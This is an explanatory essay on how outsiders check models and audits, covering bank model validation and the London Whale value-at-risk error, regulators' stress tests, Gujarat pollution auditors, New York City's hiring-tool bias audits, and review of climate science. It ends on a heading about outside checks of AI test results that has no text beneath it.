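Reviewers who work inside a bank can usually read a model's code, question the people who wrote it and ask to see the versions that failed. Developers, who often work for the business unit that will use the model, build it and run the first tests. A separate validation team then examines it, normally before the bank starts using it and again at intervals. Internal audit checks whether the validators did their work properly, without repeating it. Government examiners then review the whole process, and sometimes the models themselves. Each successive group is further removed from the developers and usually knows less about the model.

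For 15 years the main American text on this system was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. It divides validation into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts how many of its credit card customers will default. To judge the model's conceptual soundness, validators ask whether the design makes sense and whether evidence supports the assumptions. If the developers used data only from years of low unemployment, the validators should ask how the model would represent a recession. Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with actual defaults, including in periods that the developers did not use to build the model. Ongoing monitoring checks that the bank still uses the model as intended, and that its customers and the economy haven't changed too much for the model to work.

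The parts of a validation can give conflicting results. In a long boom, the card model might pass every backtest even though it can't represent a recession. SR 11-7 warns that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, and calls validation an important check in those periods.

The letter's guiding principle is effective challenge, which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the trading desk's profits has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics isn't competent to object. Outsiders have more difficulty judging influence, because they can see it only when a validator tries to stop something that powerful colleagues want.

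### The London Whale

Validators at JPMorgan Chase faced that situation in January 2012, nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely investors think companies are to default. Bruno Iksil built the portfolio in London, and other traders called him the London Whale because his positions were big enough to move the market.

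In mid-January the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank above their value-at-risk limits. The bank raised its overall limit for a few weeks while the office hurried to finish a new value-at-risk model that would give a lower figure. The bank's own task force reported a year later that the analyst who developed the model had never built such a model before and had asked for support that he did not get.

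JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, examined the new model. The reviewers noticed that running it required manually copying and pasting numbers between spreadsheets, and that this invited errors. They asked for only limited backtesting. They did not compare the new model's results with the old one's because they thought the new model, being more sophisticated, ought to be more accurate. They approved the model at the end of January and told the office to automate the calculation, which it never did. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office was pressing for a way to get back under its limit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the spreadsheet problems.

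With the new model, the office's value at risk fell overnight from 132 million dollars to 66 million, which put it back within its limit. The traders kept trading, and the face value of the portfolio's contracts roughly tripled in three months, from 51 billion dollars to 157 billion. In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter had been 67 million dollars. In May it returned to the old model and revised the figure to 129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least 6.2 billion dollars.

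Only after the losses began did the bank find an error in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer had meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new values. The formula divided it by their sum:

$$\text{intended: } \frac{x_1 - x_0}{(x_1 + x_0)/2} \qquad \text{used: } \frac{x_1 - x_0}{x_1 + x_0}$$

Dividing by the sum of two numbers instead of their average halved every measured movement. A rise from 100 to 110 counted as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. This made markets look calmer than they were, which lowered the value at risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes. The new model also differed from the old one by design, so the error may not explain the whole fall in value at risk.

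Backtesting would have exposed a fault of this size, but not immediately. If losses followed a normal distribution and a bank halved its 99% value at risk, losses would exceed the figure on about 12% of days, or 30 times a year instead of two or three. A month's trading would produce two or three of these exceptions, and by then the traders had made the portfolio much bigger. The reviewers could have checked sooner by running both models on the same day's positions and asking why one gave half the risk of the other. The lower figure might have been right, but it needed an explanation, and looking for one could have led them to the formula.

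Forensic Legibility, an unsigned website, argues that the reviewers considered whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to who had asked for it. That seems right. A model that lowers its sponsor's measured risk deserves more suspicion if it is proposed in the same week that the sponsor breaks a limit.

A Senate investigation found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, had received routine reports showing the breaches and the new model's effect but did not follow them up. By April 2013 JPMorgan was using at least its fourth risk model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to a news story quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

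### The new guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation and the principle of effective challenge, but relaxes several expectations for banks.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
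| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates | Only a "complex" method of this kind, not simple spreadsheet arithmetic |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Depends on rigour, not on how the bank organises its teams |
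| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| If a bank doesn't comply | The letter refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Left out |

The agencies say that they drew on experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, and that they want each bank to concentrate on the models that pose the most risk to it. This is reasonable, because a validation team that has to review a minor marketing model every year has less time for the model that sets the bank's capital. Small banks may find it especially hard to hire people who can validate models. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require them to validate models annually, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

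JPMorgan's case gives some support to the view that a review's rigour matters more than the reviewers' place in the organisation. The Model Review Group was in the right place, but it did not make the one comparison that mattered. A careful colleague of the developer might have done better. Separate teams can also share assumptions, as when student programmers at two universities made the same mistakes.

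But an examiner can see at once who reports to whom, whereas judging whether a validation was rigorous means repeating part of it. A bank that wants a cheap validation can more easily claim that it was rigorous than that a separate team did it. Separation is also meant to protect reviewers from the kind of pressure that JPMorgan's investment office applied. SR 26-2 still requires "sufficient independence" for effective challenge and mentions conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. It drops the older statement that validators generally have no stake in the result.

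The promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance may matter more. Neither letter had the force of law, but a validator who wanted to delay a profitable model could warn colleagues that examiners would object. That gave the validator some of the influence that effective challenge depends on. Examiners can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", but that is harder to prove than a departure from guidance, and easiest to prove after the bank has lost money. Fear of criticism can also encourage banks to produce long documents for examiners instead of testing their models harder, and the new text removes some of the reason to produce them.

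The narrower definition would probably still have covered JPMorgan's model, since a value-at-risk model is based on statistical theory whatever software runs it. But the definition could exclude a simple spreadsheet that prepares numbers for a model, and an error there can do just as much damage.

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Parts of the guidance do fit these systems badly. Validators can check the theory behind a model that predicts loan defaults, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a large language model gives a particular answer. For ordinary models, the agencies suggest that comparing a model with others may sometimes be more practical than evaluating its theory. They could have offered similar advice for generative AI.

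The exclusion of generative and agentic AI also leaves the least understood models with the least guidance. Banks buy many of these models from vendors that keep the code and training data private. For other purchased models, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to understand the design and development data as well as they can, and to keep comparing the results with outcomes. A bank that replaced a statistical model with an AI agent could move the decision outside that advice, although its own governance would still have to cover the agent. Other machine-learning models remain within the guidance. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

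### What regulators found when they looked themselves

Regulators have another reason not to rely on banks' own reviews. A bank must hold capital, which absorbs losses, equal to at least a set percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Many large banks can calculate the weights with their own models if a supervisor approves. A model that estimates lower risks lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank gains from errors that understate risk and loses from those that overstate it.

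One way to check such models is to have every bank apply its own to the same assets. For a report published in January 2013, the Basel Committee sent more than a dozen large banks a set of hypothetical trading portfolios and asked how much capital their models would require. For one diversified portfolio, the answers ranged from about 13 to 34 million euros. Some of the gap arose because supervisors apply larger multipliers to some banks than to others. Much of the rest came from ordinary modelling choices, such as how many years of market data to use and how much weight to give recent days.

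In a second exercise that year, 32 banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, companies and other banks. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky each one was. The Committee calculated that these differences could move a bank's reported capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10%, although most banks were within one point.

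This check takes little work and needs no access to the code. Banks' published figures differ partly because the banks own different things, and testing the models on the same portfolio removes that difference. When two models' estimates for the same portfolio differ by a factor of 2.6, at least one of them is badly wrong for setting capital. But the test can't show which, and it can't find an error that all the banks share, like the one about house prices before 2008.

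The European Central Bank (ECB) chose the more expensive option of sending inspectors to banks. Its targeted review of internal models, which ended in 2021, covered 65 banks and included 200 on-site investigations. The inspectors recorded more than 5,000 findings. The ECB's corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about 275 billion euros, or 12% of the total for the models it examined.

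A bank with 14 euros of capital for every 100 euros of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 14%. If inspectors raise the risk-weighted assets to 105 euros, the ratio falls to 13.3%. On average, the review lowered banks' ratios by a similar amount, roughly 0.7 percentage points.

These models had been through the banks' own validation, and supervisors had generally approved them, so the number of findings suggests that both missed a good deal. The inspectors were checking whether the models met European rules, so a finding could concern poor documentation or too little data as well as an estimate that was too low, and the total is not a count of wrong predictions. Part of the 275 billion was a deliberate margin for uncertainty. The ECB concluded that the banks could keep using their models once they had corrected the faults. Still, if the errors had been innocent and equally likely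 in either direction, the corrections would probably have cancelled out more than they did.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, tested more directly whether banks understate risk, using loans by German banks after the rules first allowed internal models. The models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans assessed with the banks' own models had lower estimated risk than loans still under the older, standard method, but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that loan officers knew about risk that was missing from the models' estimates. Both groups of loans went through the recession of 2008 and 2009, which could have made any model look too optimistic, so the recession alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

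Matthew Plosser and João Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for large American loans that several banks had made jointly. Since the banks were assessing the same borrower, differences in the loans could not explain differences in the estimates. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that after a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its value at risk more often. In both studies, banks' risk estimates were more optimistic when the banks had more to gain from low estimates.

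Like JPMorgan's investment office, Silicon Valley Bank changed how it measured a risk instead of reducing it. In 2022 its model showed that rising interest rates would reduce the bank's economic value, meaning the value of its assets minus that of its deposits and debts, by more than its own limit allowed. The bank changed a single assumption, about how long customers would leave their deposits, and the measured risk fell. After the bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed the failure and judged the change poorly supported.

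### Whether a regulator should publish its own model

A regulator can avoid banks' incentives by running its own model, but then outsiders need a way to check the regulator. Publishing the model is the obvious solution, and the United States tried it with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee home loans. In 1992 Congress ordered their regulator to create a stress test, a simulation of how much the companies would lose in a crisis. The regulator issued the test as a formal rule in 2001. It simulated ten years of large interest rate changes and heavy mortgage defaults, with the defaults based on a group of southern states in the 1980s. The rule set out the equations and their coefficients, so anyone with the data could calculate the result.

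Both companies still met the test's capital requirement based on June 2008 figures. In September the government took control of them, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them.

Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, blame two faults. The regulator never updated the model's equations while the rule was in force, although mortgages had changed a great deal, and it simulated much too mild a fall in house prices. When the researchers re-estimated the model on newer loans, it predicted larger losses.

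Publishing the model contributed to this but did not make it inevitable. Because the model was part of a rule, the regulator could change it only through a formal procedure, and the companies would have opposed any change that raised their requirements. The companies could also work out in advance which loans needed little capital. But the regulator could have proposed new coefficients every year and did not. Congress had also written part of the scenario into the law. Outsiders did not force a correction in the seven years the model was public, even though anyone could have compared its predictions with the defaults on recent loans.

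The Federal Reserve began annual stress tests of large banks after the financial crisis. Each year it describes an imaginary recession, with a path for unemployment, house prices and other variables. Its models estimate how much each bank would lose, and the results help to set an extra capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. For years the Federal Reserve published descriptions of the models and loss rates for sample loans, but not the full equations. It relied on its own validation team and, from 2012 on, a council of outside academics to check the models.

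Keeping the model secret makes the test harder to game. Suppose a published model predicts that two kinds of loan will each lose 4% in a recession, but bankers know that one kind pays more interest and will lose 8%. A bank can move 10 billion dollars from the safer kind to the riskier one. The predicted loss on that money stays at 400 million dollars, while the true loss rises to 800 million. A model's mistakes do more harm once banks can look for them, and passing the test is then weaker evidence that a bank is safe.

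The banks also had a fair complaint, because a model that determines how much capital they need could contain errors they had no way to find. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve said it would revise the test, and banking groups sued it the same month. According to Hintze (2026), the groups complained in the suit that the opaque models gave volatile and sometimes unfair results.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its stress-test models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, as well as the alternatives it had considered, and to invite public comment every year. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had previously led bank supervision, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr 2025), he predicted that banks would shift into assets whose risks the models underestimated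 and would arrange temporary hedges to look safer on the day of the test. He also expected the comments to weaken the models over time, because banks would object only where a model overstated their losses.

Barr also worried that banks would have less reason to maintain different models of their own if the published model determined how much capital they must hold, and that a "model monoculture" could develop. The banks would then miss any risks that the Federal Reserve missed, and might all buy the assets whose risk its model underestimated. Comparisons between banks' models, like those the Basel Committee made, would become less useful because the models would be too alike.

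The proposal changed the models as well as publishing them. According to Barr, the new versions of the credit, market and operational risk models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, equivalent to $115 billion. According to the proposal, a new model of banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies partly on estimates from the industry, which would have a reason to make them more optimistic.

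Some of these objections depend on who comments. Academics and consumer groups could point out risks that the banks leave out, but only if they can see the models. However, a bank with billions of dollars at stake will pay people to study hundreds of pages of equations every year, and few others will. More comments would do less to solve the gaming problem. The Federal Reserve could instead have shown the full models to a few independent reviewers in confidence, much as Florida does with hurricane models. Publication can't be undone, and Barr complained that the Federal Reserve had released the details before asking whether it should.

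The new process soon delayed the use of new results. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones with models that incorporated public comments. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) said this was the stagnation he had warned of, because the banks' requirements would no longer reflect their current risks. This is the same kind of problem as using the same equations for seven years, though a single pause during a change of system is much less serious.

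The Federal Reserve still ran the test in 2026, generally with the 2025 models, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020. The proposed model changes can't explain much of that result, since the Federal Reserve had not yet adopted most of them. The banks may have been stronger, or the test's recession may have been milder. Barr had described the proposed scenario as at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests, and the final version was much the same.

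The Federal Reserve's board approved the stress test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against. Under the final rules, which largely follow the proposal, the public can comment every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two test results (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news article). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of the requirements without materially changing their overall level.

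Averaging alone could have that effect. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is a bank's result in year *t*, the change in its average from one year to the next is

$$\frac{x_t + x_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{x_t - x_{t-2}}{2}$$

When results vary independently around a steady level, averaging typically halves the change. That helps if most of the variation is noise in the models or comes from the choice of scenario. But if a bank has really become riskier, only half of the increase counts in the first year.

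Banking groups welcomed the rules and said that openness would make the test more accurate. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the regulator to stop using the test to set capital and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge the banks' own assumptions. Banks would then gain less from gaming the model, and supervisors could change it whenever they found a new risk. But supervisors would need another way to set the buffers and would have to persuade banks to act on results that no longer automatically affected their capital.

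## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Issuers paid for the credit ratings that failed in 2008, but the rating agencies also shared the market's optimism about house prices, so it is hard to tell how much the payments contributed to the failures. A cleaner test would compare reviewers who do the same work but are chosen and paid differently, with someone checking all their work. Economists ran such an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. These auditors measured factory emissions, so the results apply to model reviewers only by analogy.

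### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required some polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably didn't take all the samples a proper audit needs.

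The researchers worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The other plants stayed under the existing rules. Late in the second year, the researchers had readings repeated at a sample of plants in both groups.

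Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. The repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures lay just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The table covers all the pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the others, on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation.

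| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Violations that auditors reported as within the limit | 65% | 14% |
| A pass multiplies the odds of compliance by | 1.5 | 7 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

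About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, who had the most to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

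They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for being lenient would still win business, even with occasional repeat checks.

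The repeat checks would be the hardest part to copy for models, because an engineer can measure a chimney again ten days later, but no measurement can show whether a reviewer should have objected to an assumption. The nearest equivalents are to plant known faults in a model for the reviewer to find, or to have a second reviewer examine the model without seeing the first one's report.

### Hiring tools in New York City

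In New York City, the companies under review choose and pay their auditors. Under a city law enforced since July 2023, an employer may use software that scores or selects job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The calculation, set out in the rules that accompany the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), is simple. The auditor finds the share of each racial and sex group that the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the most selected group:

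$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

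If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences that matter to applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so their ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a quarter of a man's.

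The audit also does not test whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A tool that picked people at random would usually get excellent ratios.

Missing data can make the ratios unreliable too. The city's example leaves out 250 applicants whose race or sex was unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640 and the ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of worst case to published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

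Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool or might have decided its tool was exempt. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

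The rules bar auditors who helped build the tool, or who work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but they let an employer hire a firm it already knows. In interviews for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), many auditors said they had existing relationships with the companies they audited, and some early audits were done by another department of the same employer. Auditors also had trouble getting data from software companies and little guidance on which data to use. One said that a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

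An employer can also see the results before deciding whether to publish. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below the four-fifths threshold, but nearly all of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above it. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for breaking the law is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client with a bad result to keep it private.

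Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 published audits, of which 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This needn't conflict with the earlier result, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one places it in the 53%. Some employers, then, do publish unflattering figures. But the audits varied greatly in quality. In some, the auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results could not measure bias in the real tool.

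The state comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The auditors also phoned the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

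The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has also become generally more aggressive under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement could lead employers to publish more audits, but the law would still let them choose their auditors and keep using tools with bad audit results.

### Open review of climate reports

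The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, lets expert reviewers select themselves. Its reports assess published research, including climate model projections, and experts and governments comment on successive drafts. Anyone can register as an expert reviewer by declaring their own expertise, so the IPCC (2024) warns that having been a reviewer is not in itself a qualification. Reviewers are unpaid, and the final report lists their names.

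About 2,000 expert reviewers sent more than 140,000 comments on the IPCC's fifth assessment, completed in 2014, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC*. That is roughly 170 comments for each of the 830 or so lead authors and review editors.

IPCC authors must respond to every comment, and review editors, who work alongside them, check that they have dealt with the substantive points. The authors can reject a comment, but the IPCC publishes the comments and responses after it finishes the report, so anyone can read why. This gives critics more influence than they would have by publishing an objection that the authors could ignore.

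Requiring authors to respond to reviewers doesn't ensure that they respond well. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, investigated in 2010 and found that the authors had not considered those comments carefully enough. Authors may also be more receptive to some reviewers than others. Governments' comments on the summary of the IPCC's latest report on cutting emissions were more likely to succeed when the relevant section had authors from the same country.

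Open review is also a limited check on models. Reviewers read what the authors write about the models, but they don't receive the code or payment for running it. Volunteers comment on what interests them, so a controversial paragraph may attract hundreds of comments while an important but dull table gets none. Most reviewers with the necessary knowledge also come from the same field as the authors, although open registration lets dissenters take part.

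### A critic rebuilds the temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that the existing global temperature records were reliable. Critics had complained that many weather stations stood near buildings or car parks, that growing cities had warmed nearby stations, and that scientists had chosen and adjusted the data in ways that exaggerated the warming. In 2010 Muller helped start Berkeley Earth to build a new record. One of its early funders was a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist whose money had also supported groups opposed to climate regulation.

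The team used data from about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier records used. When a station's readings jumped because someone had moved it or changed its instruments, the researchers split the series in two instead of adjusting it by hand. They also compared rural stations with the full set to see whether cities had distorted the average.

In 2011 they announced that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to what the existing records showed. City warming and poorly placed stations had made little difference to the global trend.

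A critic's endorsement is informative because a critic would probably have objected to any faults. Suppose a sympathetic reviewer would endorse 95% of sound records and 60% of faulty ones. Their endorsement multiplies the odds that a record is sound by only about 1.6. If a critic would endorse 60% of sound records and 5% of faulty ones, their endorsement multiplies the odds by 12.

An objection from the sympathetic reviewer is stronger evidence of a fault than one from the hostile reviewer. The sympathetic reviewer objects to 40% of faulty records but only 5% of sound ones, so their objection multiplies the odds of a fault by 8. The hostile reviewer objects to 95% of faulty records and 40% of sound ones, so theirs multiplies the odds by only 2.4. If a critic would object whatever the evidence, an outsider can learn only from the reasons they give, not from the fact that they objected.

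The larger data set and the different method were further reasons to take the result seriously. Some critics still rejected it, including Anthony Watts, a blogger who had campaigned about badly placed weather stations and had promised beforehand to accept whatever the team found.

Berkeley Earth tested temperature data, not a climate model. A sound temperature record shows how much the world has warmed, but not whether models can predict future warming. It can help check them, though, and Hausfather and colleagues scored old projections against five records, including Berkeley Earth's. In 2012 Muller went further and argued that humans had caused almost all of the warming, largely because a simple curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the record well. That was weaker evidence, since other explanations might fit the record too.

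### The Energy Department's panel

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to review climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were well-known critics of mainstream views. Curry had also worked on Berkeley Earth's first papers. Wright chose the five shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

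The group drafted *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* in about two months. The department published it on 29 July, the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions. The agency cited the report in its proposal.

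The five authors argued that climate models offer little guidance on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, because their estimates of the warming from a doubled concentration range from 1.8°C to 5.7°C. They said that models generally run "hot", simulating more warming in recent decades than has occurred, both at the surface and in the lower atmosphere. In their view, combining such models with implausibly high emissions scenarios exaggerates future warming.

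Climate scientists had already recognised that several newer models were too sensitive and that most models warm the upper air over the tropics too much. For that reason, the IPCC's 2021 report combined several kinds of evidence, including past climates and measured warming, rather than simply averaging the models. It put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5°C to 4°C. The wide range of the raw model results is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the IPCC's own estimate was.

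The climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a long rebuttal by more than 85 scientists, who accused the five of citing studies selectively and misrepresenting some of them. Zeke Hausfather objected to how the report used his team's study of past projections. The report took a supplementary graph comparing assumed with actual carbon dioxide levels, but left out the main result, that most of the old models had predicted warming well. The graph was relevant to whether emissions scenarios had been too high, but a reader who saw only that part of the study would get a misleading idea of how well the models had done.

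In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published their own assessment, which addressed the endangerment finding but did not go through the five authors' claims about models one by one. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt*, the Academies concluded that the evidence of harm to people from human-caused greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute and had grown stronger since 2009.

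The authors had partly anticipated the charge of selectiveness. They wrote in the preface that they had concentrated on topics that recent assessments had played down or left out, and that the department had promised not to interfere with the text. Several of them later defended the report in articles and blog posts. But Wright disbanded the group in early September, just after the public comment period ended, so it never officially responded to the comments.

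Two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued. A 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have fairly balanced membership, hold open meetings and keep public records. The government argued that the climate working group was exempt because it had only exchanged information with officials. In September, federal judge William Young ruled that the exemption did not apply, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025). In December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law's openness rules, and Young ordered it to hand over the working group's records (Clark, 2025, *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*).

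Federal employees had reviewed the report before publication, but the government withheld their names. In January 2026, Young ordered the release of the names and some other records. According to the journalist Lisa Friedman, the plaintiffs said the emails showed political appointees passing on instructions to produce a "slanted" report. That is the plaintiffs' reading, but it conflicts with the promise of independence described in the preface.

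On 30 January Young declared that the group had not been exempt from the law. The judgment was about how the government had set up the group, not whether the group's claims were right. Young did not order the report's withdrawal, and the department said it remained part of the public record.

The group's makeup doesn't show that its claims were wrong, and other scientists had good reason to check them. But Wright could have expected these five to find fault with climate models, so their criticism was weak evidence that the models were faulty. A panel with both critics and model builders might have produced a list of agreed faults, which would have been more informative to outsiders.

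### Selection, payment and the power to force a response

Having someone other than the modellers choose the reviewer is not enough if that person wants a particular answer. Wright did not build climate models, but belonged to an administration that wanted to repeal the rules those models supported. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, prevents both kinds of favouritism. It works best when many reviewers can do the job, and more than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. A specialised model might have only a handful of qualified reviewers, most of whom know its builders. In that case, each side could nominate some of the reviewers, as parties to an arbitration often do.

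The size of the fee matters as well as who pays it. The old fee in Gujarat was too low for honest work, so a central fund that paid the same amount might have changed little. Companies could still pay through a levy that doesn't depend on what the reviewer finds.

Even an honest report may have no effect if nobody has to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, which probably explains why more accurate audits led to less pollution. New York's law does not require anyone to act on a bad ratio. The IPCC's authors must at least explain why they reject a comment, which is a useful minimum for models when no regulator can order changes.

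New York could fix one of the worst weaknesses in its law without changing who pays for audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the city for a public archive. If auditors had to register each audit before starting and send the results directly to the city, an employer could no longer pay for an audit and then withhold a bad result.

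## Outside checks of AI test results

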